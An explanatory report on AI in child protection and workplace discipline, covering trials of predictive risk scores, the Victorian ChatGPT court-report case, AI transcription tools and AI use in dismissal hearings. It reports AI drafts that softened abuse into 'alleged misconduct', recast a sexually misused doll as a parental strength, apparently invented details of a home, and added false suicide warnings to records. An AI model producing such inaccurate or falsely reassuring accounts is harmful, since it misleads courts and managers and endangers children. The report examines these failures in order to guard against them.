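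The assumption in the third row favours the score-only rule, since some of those children probably needed the investigation they received. Even so, staff with the score did slightly better than the rule under realistic assumptions about the benefit of an investigation. The difference was not statistically significant, so it is plausible but unproven that people and software together do better than software alone.

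A rule requiring staff to investigate every child with the top score of 20 might have helped when staff could not see the score. Among the children with that score whom they did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, compared with only 0.1 when staff could see the score. Staff who could see the score had apparently already found most of the children whom the rule would have caught, although this comparison is also uncertain (p = 0.07).

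### More placements in Northampton County

*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a trial of 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, Pennsylvania. Supervisors who decided which cases needed closer scrutiny received a risk score alongside the usual records. Children with the highest predicted risk then received more services and entered foster care more often, while little changed for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell.

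In Larimer County, by contrast, staff with the score did not direct more investigations or services to high-scoring children. Baron told StateScoop in *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* that the Northampton score was only a nudge to pay particular attention to a family, not an instruction to remove a child. But removals of high-scoring children rose there, and a score that leads to more removals partly fulfils its own prediction. If the county later retrained the tool on those cases, the tool would look more accurate than it was.

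The fall in later reports is encouraging, but a new report is weaker evidence of harm than an injury. People may also be less likely to report a child who is already in foster care. If so, foster placements would explain some of the fall, whether or not they were right for the children.

An earlier use of the tool in Northampton shows how a small procedural rule can weaken human review. According to LehighValleyNews.com's *New AI tool helps Northampton Co. determine which child abuse reports to investigate*, screeners first decided without seeing the score, and a supervisor approved every decision not to investigate. But if the tool then gave a score from 1 to 8, the supervisor did not have to read the file, so the score took the place of a second human review. A screener's mistake could get through when a child with no history is the subject of a serious new allegation, because the score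 may well be low.

### What staff said about the score in Douglas County

The randomised trial in Douglas County began in February 2019 and lasted a year, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Allegheny County's review reports that the score cut the time spent on each referral by about 5%. Grimon and Mills note that the trial was too small to detect effects on what later happened to the children, partly because of disruption from the pandemic.

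The most useful evidence from the Douglas trial is what staff said in their meetings. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) analyses word-for-word transcripts of 41 meetings, in which teams discussed 207 referrals. Only some teams had the score, and they were told to reach a first view before looking at it.

Scores in the middle of the 1-to-20 range frustrated staff. One worker called a 12 "a very neutral number" and did not know what it meant. The screen also showed the probability of the child's removal from home for each score, but the teams discussed only the score. They had to decide whether to investigate, and nobody had told them what probability would justify an investigation.

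When a score matched their view, staff accepted it and moved on. When it did not, they usually explained why the tool was wrong, saying that it gave too much weight to old reports or missed something recent, such as a divorce. One team decided not to investigate a child who scored 19 because officials had already looked into the earlier concerns. Eiermann and colleagues found no statistical association between the scores and the decisions.

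The researchers identified only two referrals in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had planned to take no action on an allegation of physical abuse that lacked important details. After seeing a score of 16, they reconsidered some cuts that might have been scratches. In the other, a team was content to take no action on an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 made one worker uncomfortable, and the team alerted the colleagues handling that case. Both changes seem defensible on the evidence, and the workers could have explained them without mentioning the score.

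Two changes in 207 referrals doesn't measure how often the score influences decisions, because some of the teams had no score. The transcripts also leave out workers who thought differently but didn't say so. Staff knew that researchers were recording them, and the tool was still new, so they may have been keener than usual to show independent judgement.

Haim and Vaithianathan also found small effects in a large county in the western United States. A technical limitation there meant staff could see scores in morning meetings but not afternoon ones. They analysed about 130,000 records, each for one person on one referral. Access to the score reduced investigations of low-risk families but had no effect on investigations of higher-risk ones, and its influence faded over time. The study was not a randomised trial, and Vaithianathan helped to develop such tools.

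### When Allegheny County displayed the wrong scores

Soon after Allegheny County introduced its tool in August 2016, a technical fault caused some database searches to return zeros instead of the correct information. Staff unknowingly saw wrong scores, which made it possible to study whether they would follow them. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, extends their 2020 analysis by comparing the displayed scores with those the tool should have shown.

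Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. In particular, they tended not to dismiss a family just because the displayed score was mistakenly low. They had information from the call and could look up the family's records, so they could notice a serious history that the score had missed.

The test is limited because the errors were often small, such as a score of 13 that should have been 15, and gave staff little to resist. Fogliato and colleagues also found slight automation bias in one group of cases. If a child's predicted risk of removal was 18 or more, screeners needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate, which gave them a reason to go along with a high score even when the call did not justify it.

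Allegheny County has since strengthened its default decisions. Scores of 18 to 20 now trigger a "high-risk protocol" if the household includes a child under 16, and the software preselects an investigation. Scores of 1 to 12 trigger a "low-risk protocol" if every child is at least seven, and the software preselects no investigation. Supervisors can override either default, and the county reports that they regularly do. But some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool, or were reluctant to do the extra work needed to disagree, according to interviews described in the county's review.

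*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that newer screeners' decisions matched the scores more closely than the decisions of senior staff who had worked without the tool. Newer staff may make better use of the score, or they may have less confidence in their own judgement. Either way, a county that measures overrides in the first year could find fewer once its experienced staff have left.

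### Why these staff deferred less than participants in hiring experiments

Participants in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment reproduced a simulated AI's bias almost exactly. Child protection staff probably followed their tool less closely for several reasons.

Screening staff had information that the tool did not. In Larimer County, the agency deliberately used a model that relied mainly on past records and left staff to assess the current allegation. Grimon and Mills think this division of work reminded staff that their own work still mattered. A recruiter with five CVs and a ranking based on the same CVs has no such extra information.

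Staff in Larimer and Douglas counties also discussed each case as a group, so anyone who wanted to follow the score might have to persuade colleagues who had just heard the allegation. Grimon and Mills could not show that larger teams prevented more harm, but they found signs that larger teams made fairer decisions.

Larimer's managers encouraged staff to consult the score but did not require it. More importantly, the tool predicted removal and did not recommend whether to investigate, so a team could accept that a child's score was accurate and still decide that another visit would achieve nothing.

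Knowing what goes into the score is a weaker explanation, because staff in all three counties departed from the scores even though their knowledge varied. Larimer's staff knew the inputs, but several workers in Douglas did not, and some admitted that they had not read the training material. Allegheny's screeners did not know how the tool weighted its data and sometimes reran it with slightly different information to find out. To depart from a score, staff may only need to understand the main thing it leaves out.

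No trial has varied these features one at a time, so nobody knows which of them matters most.

### Objections to scoring families

**Families cannot challenge a score they never see.** The Associated Press found that families and their lawyers in Allegheny County are not allowed to see the scores. The county replies that the score affects only the decision to investigate. Investigators never see it, so it should not influence their view of the parents. This safeguard is sensible, but an investigation is itself intrusive. A parent who could see the score and the records behind it might notice that an old allegation concerned someone else. During the Allegheny fault, nobody outside the agency could have noticed that a family's history had been replaced with zeros.

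**Disabled parents may receive higher scores.** LehighValleyNews.com reports that an Associated Press investigation found signs of this in Allegheny County, and that the US Department of Justice began its own investigation. The Colorado model excluded disability, but other data, such as a record of support from social services, can still reveal it. The published results of the Larimer and Northampton trials do not compare disabled parents with others, so an agency that uses such a score should make that comparison itself.

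**The evidence on racial bias is more favourable to the tools than critics expected, although a model trained on past decisions may repeat the bias in them.** Before Allegheny County introduced its tool, staff investigated referrals about Black children 11 percentage points more often than those about White children. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) estimates that the tool reduced this gap by 3.3 points and roughly halved the gap in removals, cutting it by about 1.7 points. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan have worked on such tools. Fogliato and colleagues found no significant change in disparities, but they studied an earlier version of the tool and used different methods.

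Baron and colleagues found no evidence that the score widened racial disparities in Northampton County. The Larimer results are harder to interpret. Among children with below-average scores, teams that could not see the score were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate Black children than others, and this gap largely disappeared among teams that could see it. But only 170 children in the trial were Black, and some groups in this comparison contained as few as 23. The estimated gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income fell by 50% to 80%, but none of these changes was statistically significant. An earlier version of Grimon and Mills's paper reported a highly significant combined result, which they withdrew after finding a software error.

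**Poorer families leave more records.** A family that claims food assistance and uses public services appears in official databases more often than one that pays for a private therapist. StateScoop cites a United Nations report which found that more than 75% of American children in foster care were placed there because of alleged neglect, which often reflects poverty. A model that predicts removal may therefore rate a family as more dangerous because it is poor.

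Defenders of risk scores can fairly reply that staff already look up most of the same records, and that the usual alternative is a checklist, which also has faults. Allegheny County cites a Californian comparison in which 75% of the children a model rated as highest risk later entered foster care, compared with 50% of those a standard checklist rated as highest risk. This shows that the model was better at predicting placement, but it does not answer critics, who distrust that kind of outcome. Larimer's hospital data provide a better reply, because low-income children seem to have benefited at least as much as others.

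The effects of a risk score depend on how an agency uses it. Grimon and Mills estimate that automatically investigating the top-scoring 30% would have led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than staff chose to make, with no sign of a greater reduction in harm. Risks may also remain when staff use scores later in a case. Eiermann (2024) analysed more than a million maltreatment investigations in *Algorithmic Risk Scoring and Welfare State Contact Among US Children*. According to Haim and Vaithianathan's summary, he found that racial gaps narrowed but intervention in poor families possibly increased.

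### What the trials mean for a ban on AI influence

A rule that AI must not influence safeguarding decisions would have kept the score from Larimer's staff. The trial's central estimate is that this would have led to about 34 more hospital visits for injuries per 1,000 reported children during the follow-up period, with a margin of error from 3 fewer to 71 more. Anyone who proposes a total ban should explain why it is worth that possible harm.

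An English council has different records, legal thresholds and population, so it could not assume that a model built on Colorado's families would work. It would need to check the model against its own past cases, including outcomes recorded outside children's services, such as hospital visits. A randomised trial would then show whether staff make better decisions with the score. Larimer's tool cost about $280,000 over its first two years, so a small council might reasonably prefer to spend the money on another social worker.

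The trials do not justify letting a chatbot read a referral and advise on it. They tested scores that left out the current allegation, which may be why staff kept using their own judgement. Text-generating tools can summarise the allegation as well as the history, so staff would have much less information that the software lacks.

A council that permits a tested score can set a narrower rule than banning the score from influencing decisions. The supervisor must read the current allegation and give reasons for the decision that would stand without the score. Nobody may close a referral unread because the score is low, and investigators should not receive the score. The council should also test when to show staff the score. Larimer's teams saw it before they deliberated and appear to have benefited, whereas Douglas's teams formed a view first and rarely changed it. Other differences between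 the counties may explain this, but the contrast suggests that asking staff to decide before they see the score could protect their independence and lose much of the benefit.

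## Writing safeguarding reports and case notes with AI

A written report can affect what happens to a child even if it recommends nothing, because the manager or court deciding the case often knows the family only through the facts in the report and how they are worded. If "he hit her" becomes "there was a physical altercation", the reader may think the child is safer than she is. Staff can see a risk score and challenge it, but an AI draft reads like a colleague's account of the case.

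### The court report in Victoria

In about September 2023, a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria used ChatGPT to draft a report for the Children's Court. The state's privacy regulator, the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), reported on the case in *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024).

The case concerned a young child whose parents had been charged with sexual offences, though not against the child. The Department of Families, Fairness and Housing, which runs child protection in Victoria, had already obtained interim orders removing the child from the parents' care. The worker's report had to assess the risks to the child and the parents' ability to provide care, to help the court decide whether the child needed longer-term protection.

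The report recorded that the father had used the child's doll for sexual purposes, but later presented the same doll as one of the "age-appropriate toys" the parents had provided, and counted this as a notable strength in how they supported the child's development. The department also found that the report had reduced sexual and violent behaviour to "alleged misconduct".

The team manager reviewed the report and signed it off, and it went to the court. About a week later, on the day of another hearing, a departmental lawyer read it and was troubled by the odd language and the poor risk assessment. The lawyer suspected that ChatGPT had been used and reported the concern. The department withdrew the report, submitted a new one and told the people affected. The errors did not change the department's or the court's decisions about the child.

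The worker admitted using ChatGPT to save time and make the work look more professional, for example by turning bullet points into full paragraphs. A paragraph connects facts that a list leaves separate, so whoever writes it has to decide what those facts mean. Neither the department nor OVIC could see what the worker had typed into ChatGPT, so nobody knows exactly how the doll came to be described as a strength.

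The worker also claimed to have checked and edited ChatGPT's output. If so, two people missed the report's errors before it reached the lawyer. The manager could have caught the contradiction about the doll without opening the case file, because both descriptions were in the report. Many errors in AI drafts are harder to catch because the reader needs the original notes to find them.

### Searching for other AI drafts

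The department then reviewed all 796 cases that the worker's unit had handled over a year. In 100 of them, senior staff found signs that someone might have used ChatGPT in documents such as court reports, case notes and risk assessments. The signs included American spelling, unusually sophisticated language and overly positive descriptions of parents.

These signs are weak evidence of ChatGPT use. The reviewers also found poor practice in the unit, and sometimes disagreed about whether ChatGPT or a person had written a bad passage. The 100 cases are therefore suspected uses, and the reviewers could easily have missed well-edited drafts. The department judged that none of the 100 cases affected the assessment of risk as seriously as the court report did. OVIC examined nine samples and agreed about those.

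One of the samples described a family home with stained carpets, "a thick layer of dust" and mildew on the bathroom walls. A court would assume the worker saw these things. If ChatGPT added them because descriptions of untidy houses in its training data often mention dust and mildew, the report contains false evidence that readers can't detect from the text.

The department also searched its internet logs for July to December 2023. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13% of its workforce, had visited the ChatGPT website. The logs did not record what they typed, and some may have used it for ordinary tasks such as translation. In April 2024 the department emailed these employees to ask how they used generative AI, and ten replied. The worker's colleagues had known about the worker's use of ChatGPT for three or four months, and the worker had shown them how to use it.

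### Who was responsible

OVIC found the department responsible for two serious breaches of Victoria's privacy principles. The department had failed to take reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate and to protect it from unauthorised disclosure.

In its defence, the department pointed to its technology policy, online privacy training, code of conduct and three briefings for managers that covered the risks of generative AI. The worker had broken several parts of the technology policy, but OVIC decided that staff could not be expected to work out from general policies how to use a new kind of tool. The department had no specific rules on generative AI, had not trained front-line staff in its risks and had not restricted access to it.

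In October 2023 the department issued specific guidance telling staff not to enter client information into public tools or use them for child protection queries. OVIC considered the content broadly suitable but the guidance insufficient, because the department could not tell whether staff were following it. The guidance also told staff to weigh the benefits and risks for themselves, which weakened its prohibitions.

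The department accepted both breaches but called the case an isolated incident. It also contended that OVIC had not found any staff using generative AI to produce content for sensitive work. OVIC rejected the second claim because it had found that the worker did so in a report to a court.

OVIC assessed whether the department had met its privacy duties, so its findings do not settle what the manager or the worker, who resigned, should be accountable for. It is reasonable to ask the manager why they approved a report that contradicted itself. But the department had failed earlier, because it had never chosen or tested ChatGPT for this work. The tool therefore had no system owner, and nobody was responsible for noticing that staff were using it.

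### What replaced the ban

In September 2024 OVIC issued a compliance notice, a legally binding order that it is a criminal offence to disobey. It required the department to

- direct child protection staff not to use web-based generative AI text tools for their work;
- block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grammarly;
- look regularly for similar new tools and block those too;
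- stop child protection staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software.

The last three requirements ran from 5 November 2024 to 5 November 2026. OVIC's page on the case mentions no extension or new notice. The notice set no end date for the direction to staff, but its terms now allow the department to unblock the tools.

OVIC's general guidance for the Victorian public sector, revised in June 2026, now fills much of the gap. *Use of publicly available Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) tells organisations to keep personal information out of public tools and not to use those tools for decisions or assessments that may have consequences for individuals. A worker who repeated what happened in 2023 would therefore still break the rules.

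The rules are looser for enterprise tools, which an organisation buys and runs within its own secure systems. OVIC's *Use of enterprise Generative AI tools in the Victorian public sector* (2026) does not ban them from child protection. It asks organisations to assess the privacy risks of each use and warns that the tools may not suit some high-risk teams. It also tells organisations to take care when AI significantly influences a decision at an earlier stage, for example by summarising facts or evidence.

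While the notice was in force, the department needed OVIC's agreement to lift the blocks, and OVIC wanted "the highest standards of verifiable evidence". The department can now carry out its own assessment. This may be reasonable if the tools have improved enough. OVIC based the ban partly on the limits of AI in 2024, including its poor grasp of context, and accepted that these might change. A current model given the whole case file might well detect the contradiction about the doll. But it could not correct for a fact that the worker left out of the notes, and the worker would still have to defend the report in court.

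### When a summary leaves things out

The guidance on enterprise tools includes an invented case in which a summary changes the outcome of a complaint. A woman sends a regulator a 20-page complaint about a government department, describing serious harm and asking for $20,000. A complaints officer has AI reduce it to two pages and sends the department only this summary, which contains no recommendation. The department admits what it did but calls the matter trivial and offers $1,000. The woman refuses, and the regulator closes the case. When she finally sees the summary, she finds that it omits crucial allegations and understates the harm.

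Summaries can also describe groups of people differently. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women's health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Google's language model Gemma played down women's physical and mental health problems compared with men's when it summarised care records. Words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" appeared more often in the summaries about men. A council that uses such summaries to allocate care could give a woman less help than a man with the same needs.

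A social worker checking one woman's summary would probably not notice this, because every sentence in it could be true. The system owner can test for it by giving the tool the same notes twice, changing only the person's gender, and comparing the summaries. The LSE result concerns one model, and councils may use others, so each council needs to test the product it has bought.

### Transcription tools in social work

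Many councils now pay for AI that records a conversation, transcribes it and writes a case note or assessment from it. Parker (2025), in *Transcribing trust*, mentions Magic Notes, from the company Beam, and Minute, which the UK government's own AI team built for councils. Such tools can transcribe speech incorrectly, or transcribe it correctly and then misrepresent it in the note.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied these tools in *Scribe and Prejudice*, published in February 2026. Its researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland in 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026), which gives advice on care law. According to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page by the Christian campaigning charity CARE, the Institute says the tools have spread to 85 local authorities.

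Social workers were enthusiastic, reporting less time spent on administration, better relationships with the people they supported and a better work-life balance, according to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026). Closer attention to people also matters for accuracy, since a social worker who is not typing can watch how a child reacts when a parent answers for her. But interviews cannot measure how much time a tool saves once someone has properly checked its output. Healthcare evidence gives some reason for caution, as Durham University's *Ambient scribes as narrative technologies* describes mixed results on whether similar tools save clinicians' time or make their notes more accurate.

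The errors can be serious. CARE reports that some tools put false warnings of suicidal thoughts into official records. A false warning could lead to an unnecessary intervention, and the next social worker may copy it into an assessment without knowing where it came from. If a tool left out a real warning, the error would be harder to discover because there would be nothing on the page to question. The Institute's interviews show that such errors happen but cannot show how often.

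Social workers accepted full responsibility for what the tools wrote, but they varied widely in how accurate they thought the tools were and what they thought a human check involves, according to the passage of the report quoted in the Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice*. One person might check a note by replaying a recording, while another might only read it for anything strange. Two records marked "checked by social worker" may therefore deserve very different amounts of trust.

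The social worker is the right person to check the record because she was in the room. Social Work England, the profession's regulator, already requires social workers to keep clear and accurate records that show how they reach their decisions. But the social worker cannot know whether the tool performs worse with strong accents, young children or interpreters unless somebody has tested it. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* reports that the Institute found councils' approach to evaluation "limited and light-touch". A council that leaves all the responsibility with front-line staff expects them to make up for tests it should have run.

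People outside the profession also seem to care whether a human checks AI-written notes. *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026) compared public views of manual and automated note-taking, and of automated tools with and without human review. According to slides from the Administrative Fairness Lab at York Law School, people were quite happy with an AI note-taker if a human checked its output, and strongly disliked having no human involved, especially in social care. If a council promises families such a check, it should give staff time to do it.

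### Keeping case information confidential

A safeguarding file may contain a child's account of abuse, a parent's medical history and the name of the neighbour who reported the family. OVIC found that the Victorian worker had probably entered names and other personal details into ChatGPT, although the worker denied it. That disclosed the information to OpenAI and took it out of the department's control. The mother, father and carer described feeling anxious and overwhelmed when they found out.

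Even without names, details such as a village, the ages of three siblings and an unusual injury could identify a family. In *Funded organisations and data security*, the department in Victoria now tells the organisations it funds not to enter any client information or case notes into public AI tools. A busy worker can follow this rule more easily than they can judge what might identify someone.

An enterprise tool gives the employer more control over what the supplier can do with information, but the tool can still show that information to the wrong person inside the organisation. In one of OVIC's invented examples, a manager who will miss an HR meeting about a conduct investigation asks an AI assistant to attend and summarise it. The HR team instead discusses another employee's request for family violence leave, and the next day the assistant gives the manager a summary of that request.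 A manager or social worker who leaves a child protection meeting early could receive private information in the same way.

Before a sensitive meeting, the chair should find out whether anyone's software will be recording it. iTnews' *OVIC sets limits on GenAI tool use in external meetings* reports that OVIC bans public generative AI tools from its own meetings and prefers outside participants not to use any AI note-taker. A child protection conference may include staff from the council, police, school and health service, and one approved recording is much easier to control than a separate one for each of them.

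### What the guidance for schools covers

The statutory guidance for English schools, *Keeping children safe in education*, has treated AI mainly as an online safety issue. Its 2025 edition referred schools to the government's safety expectations for generative AI products, which explain how filtering and monitoring apply to these products.

For a designated safeguarding lead drafting a referral, the ordinary rules on records matter more. They require a clear and comprehensive summary of the concern, an account of how the school followed it up, and a note of any decisions and the outcome. Staff must also keep this information confidential and secure. A referral that changes a pupil's "he locks me in" to "there are strict boundaries at home" is not a clear summary, whether a person or software wrote it.

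Asking an AI tool to change only the tone of a document can also change its content. In another of OVIC's examples, a teacher enters a term's notes about a pupil into a public AI tool and asks for an email to the parents. The teacher dislikes the tone and regenerates the email, which changes both the tone and the opinion it expresses of the pupil. The teacher sends the new version, and the parents ask who formed that opinion.

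### Checking a drafted report

An organisation that lets AI draft safeguarding reports needs a checking procedure that would catch errors like these. The procedure below is based on the failures described above and has not been trialled.

1. **Keep the source notes with the draft.** These include handwritten notes, earlier records and any recording or transcript. If the software deletes recordings automatically, the worker should check the draft before that happens. The worker should replay the parts that matter most, such as the allegation and the child's own words, because a transcript may be wrong.

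2. **Compare each factual claim with its source note.** The worker marks where each claim came from and deletes any that has no source. If the worker remembers something that is not in the notes, they can add it as their own recollection, with the date on which they wrote it down.

3. **Read the source notes again to find what the draft left out.** Checking the draft's claims will never reveal a missing one.

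4. **Write the risk analysis without AI.** The worker should explain what the facts mean for this child, what remains uncertain and what might happen next, ideally before reading the AI's draft. Fact-checking alone might not have caught the error about the doll, because the child really did have a doll. The mistake was in what the report took it to mean.

5. **Record the tool used and what it did.** A line such as "Magic Notes drafted sections 2 and 3 from the recording of 4 March; I checked them against the recording on 5 March" is enough. If the tool later proves faulty, the organisation can find the affected reports without having to guess from the spelling.

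6. **Give the second reader the source notes.** The manager who signs off the report should trace its most important claims back to the notes and look for serious facts that are missing. The manager should then ask whether the analysis follows from the facts, and record which notes they read.

Suppose a social worker visits a six-year-old boy and his mother, and AI drafts the record. The table compares the draft with the social worker's notes.

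| AI draft | Social worker's notes | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| "Mother drinks socially at weekends." | "Says two glasses of wine on Friday. Smelled of alcohol at 10am today, Tuesday." | Give both facts and delete "socially" |
| "He is independent and makes his own breakfast." | "Gets own breakfast because 'Mum won't wake up'." | Restore the boy's explanation in his own words |
| "The home was warm and tidy." | Nothing | Delete |
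| Nothing | "Neighbour heard him crying outside late on two nights." | Add |

A manager who saw only the draft would read about a capable boy in a pleasant home and might close the case. The manager needs the notes too, because the draft is internally consistent and reading it more carefully would not reveal the problem.

The full procedure takes time, and not every document needs it. A note confirming the time of an appointment needs only a quick read, but a court report should go through every step. If checking a draft takes longer than writing the report, the worker should be free to write it without AI. When a child may be in immediate danger, a few plain sentences from the person who saw the child are more useful than a polished draft that nobody has had time to check.

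## Running a disciplinary or dismissal case when AI has been used

An employee facing dismissal can respond to the evidence before the employer decides, and can later ask an employment tribunal to examine how the employer reached its decision. If the hearing chair used AI, the tribunal may want to know what the tool produced, when the chair read it and how much it affected the result. The main test in British unfair dismissal law concerns what a person believed and why, so an employer is in a difficult position if its best evidence of that belief is a chatbot's answer.

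### What makes a dismissal fair

When an employer dismisses someone for misconduct, tribunals apply the Burchell test, named after a 1978 case about a shop worker. In *Mr G Lepiarz and Mr D Lewis v Trades Union Congress*, the list of issues for the tribunal broke the matter into five questions:

- Did the employer genuinely believe that the employee had committed misconduct?
- Did it have reasonable grounds for that belief?
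- Had it carried out a reasonable investigation by the time it formed the belief?
- Did it otherwise follow a fair procedure?
- Was dismissal within the range of reasonable responses?

The employer only needs to conclude that misconduct was more likely than not. The tribunal asks whether a reasonable employer could have dismissed the employee, rather than choosing the sanction itself. Two employers may therefore treat the same misconduct differently and both act fairly.

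AI can cast doubt on whether the employer believed the employee was guilty, whether it had good grounds for that belief, or both. Suppose a care worker signs for a resident's 8pm tablet, and a colleague finds the tablet in his room the next morning. An AI summary leaves out another colleague's statement that the resident often hides tablets in his cheek. A hearing chair who reads only the summary may honestly believe that the care worker falsified the record, but the grounds are poor because the employer held evidence that pointed the other way. Now suppose the chair reads every statement, cannot decide, and adopts the tool's verdict. The evidence might support a finding of misconduct, but it is doubtful that the chair believed the care worker was guilty.

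The procedure comes largely from a code of practice published by Acas, the public body that advises on workplace disputes. Tribunals take the code into account. Under the code, the employer should investigate, tell the employee what the allegation is, hold a meeting at which the employee can respond, and offer an appeal. Where possible, different people should handle the investigation, the hearing and the appeal. According to Mondaq's *Was the failure to provide transcripts of investigation meetings*, the employer should also normally give the employee copies of any written evidence under the code, which may include witness statements.

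These rules will soon matter to more people. Employees usually need a minimum length of service before they can claim unfair dismissal. The Employment Rights Act 2025 is due to change that period from 1 January 2027, according to *When ChatGPT writes a grievance* by the law firm BTO. BTO expects the Act to add to the pressure on tribunals.

### What AI can do at each stage

The table applies the fair dismissal test to each stage of a case. The middle column lists uses of AI that should do little harm if somebody checks the result, and the last column lists uses that could make the decision hard to defend.

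| Stage | Usually safe | Likely to undermine the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Transcribe interviews; index emails by date and sender | Rate which witness is more credible |
| Preparation for the hearing | Build a chronology that links each entry to a document | Replace the evidence with a summary that omits the employee's explanation |
| Hearing | Record and transcribe, with everyone's knowledge | Tell the chair that the employee's answers sound evasive |
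| Finding | Find a passage that the chair remembers reading | State whether the allegation is proved |
| Sanction | List the sanctions the employer imposed for similar misconduct | Propose a warning or dismissal |
| Outcome letter | Tidy the reasons that the chair has written | Supply reasons that the chair did not have |
| Appeal | Index the new documents | Give the appeal manager the same AI analysis that the first chair used |

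Even transcription needs care, because a software error could turn "I didn't sign it" into "I did sign it" and record a confession the employee never made. The employer should give the employee the transcript and a chance to correct it while the meeting is still fresh in everyone's memory, and should keep the audio until any appeal is over.

An AI tool can help the investigating officer assess credibility by pointing out inconsistencies, such as a witness giving one time in an email and another in an interview. The officer can check these quickly. But a verdict that one witness is "more truthful" gives the officer nothing to check, and it might reflect fluent English more than honesty. Managers can be poor judges of honesty too, so the officer should base any finding on evidence the employee can respond to, such as the two times, and ask the witness about the contradiction.

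An appeal loses much of its value if the appeal manager gives the same file to the same tool and gets a summary with the same omission. The appeal manager should start from the original documents and the employee's grounds of appeal.

### How much help a decision-maker can accept

Hearing chairs took advice, usually from HR, long before chatbots existed, and tribunals have had to decide how much advice is too much. One recent case, *Alom v The Financial Conduct Authority*, concerns a hearing script written by HR. Irwin Mitchell's *Is a dismissal likely to be unfair* (2025) sets out the facts.

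A colleague of Mr Alom at the regulator received a long, threatening, anonymous email shortly after the two argued in the staff canteen. An investigator decided that Mr Alom had probably sent it but rejected the colleague's other complaints. Mr Alom also faced a charge of breaching confidentiality in an email to her manager. After a hearing, the regulator dismissed him for gross misconduct.

HR had drafted a script for the manager who ran the hearing, suggesting that he call the anonymous email "one of the most unpleasant emails I've read". The script also described one of Mr Alom's earlier answers as "evasive", a word that then appeared in the dismissal letter. Mr Alom argued that the manager had prejudged the case or that HR had decided it.

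Mr Alom lost at the tribunal and at the Employment Appeal Tribunal (EAT). The EAT saw some merit in his point about how the script framed the allegations, but found no evidence that the manager had already made up his mind. Mr Alom's side had cross-examined the manager, and the EAT said in its judgment, published by The National Archives, that the tribunal was entitled to accept that "the decision was his alone" and that the manager had considered what Mr Alom said.

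By analogy, a chair who read some AI output before the hearing has not necessarily made the dismissal unfair. The chair would have to explain the decision in their own words under questioning, and show that the employee's answers could have changed it. The analogy is limited because a tribunal can ask an HR adviser why she wrote "evasive" but cannot usefully cross-examine a chatbot. A script is also a single document, whereas a manager may exchange forty messages with an AI tool and drift towards a conclusion without noticing.

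Irwin Mitchell says HR may advise on law and procedure, explain which sanctions are available and report what other employees received for similar misconduct, but should not advise on guilt or on which sanction to choose. The same limits work well for AI tools. A tool may find three earlier cases of falsified records, as an HR adviser could, but it should not add that "dismissal is appropriate here".

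*Alom* also suggests that the employer should limit the AI tool to documents that both sides have. Mr Alom never received the transcripts of his colleague's interviews. The EAT accepted this partly because the managers who heard the case and the appeal had not seen them either, so the transcripts played no part in their decisions. If an AI assistant can search the whole case folder and uses an interview transcript to answer the chair's question, the chair has relied on evidence that the employee never had a chance to answer.

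Rhodes and Hornsey (2026), in *Generative AI and dismissal*, recommend a stricter approach: the decision-maker must review the evidence personally, decide which allegations to uphold and why, and only then use generative AI, to help draft the outcome letter. They compare a chair who relies on AI to assess guilt to one whose decision HR has improperly influenced. They warn that it may not help the chair to say afterwards that they agreed with the tool, because a tribunal will look at what informed the decision at the time.

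Part of their reasoning is that generative AI predicts the next word and cannot form a belief. That argument is weaker than it looks, because the test concerns the employer's belief. A chair may rely on a bank statement, which can't form a belief either. The question is whether the chair understood the material, tested it and was persuaded by it.

Their rule would also prevent a chair who has read everything and written down a provisional view from asking a secure tool to look for evidence against it, which might make hearings fairer. If the tool finds an overlooked statement about the resident who hides tablets, the chair can read it and think again. This carries some legal risk, and a cautious employer may prefer to give the task to a second manager, but the employee would be better off than if nobody had looked.

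The employee should know who is deciding, whatever help the chair uses. Howard Kennedy's *AI in employment procedures* calls this a fundamental requirement of a fair process, and notes that tribunals have already seen difficulties where the roles of the hearing officer and the HR adviser were unclear. The law firm thinks the problem gets worse if a manager uses AI to resolve disputed facts or summarise evidence. The simplest remedy is to tell the employee which tools the employer has used, and for what, early enough before the hearing for them to object.

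### The prompts a tribunal may read

An employee may also learn about the AI later, from the employer's records. Rhodes and Hornsey explain that tribunals treat anything that records relevant information as a document. That is likely to include the manager's prompts, the files they uploaded and the AI's answers. A tribunal could compare these with the evidence and the dismissal letter.

The time of a prompt may matter as much as its wording. Suppose a hearing is due to begin at 11am, and at 9.10am the chair types "write a letter dismissing her for falsifying the medication record". The employee's lawyer could use that prompt as strong evidence that the chair had decided the outcome before the hearing. If the chair had instead given the tool a page of reasons the next day and asked for a clearer version, the record would help the employer by showing that the chair had reasons before using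 the tool.

Employees will not always get this material. Lewis Silkin's *AI in the employment tribunal* (2025) notes that tribunals are overburdened and reluctant to admit a broad new category of documents. Simply asking "Did you use ChatGPT?" may look like a fishing expedition. Employees have a better chance with a narrow request clearly linked to the dispute, such as one for any AI summary of a particular interview that the hearing chair received.

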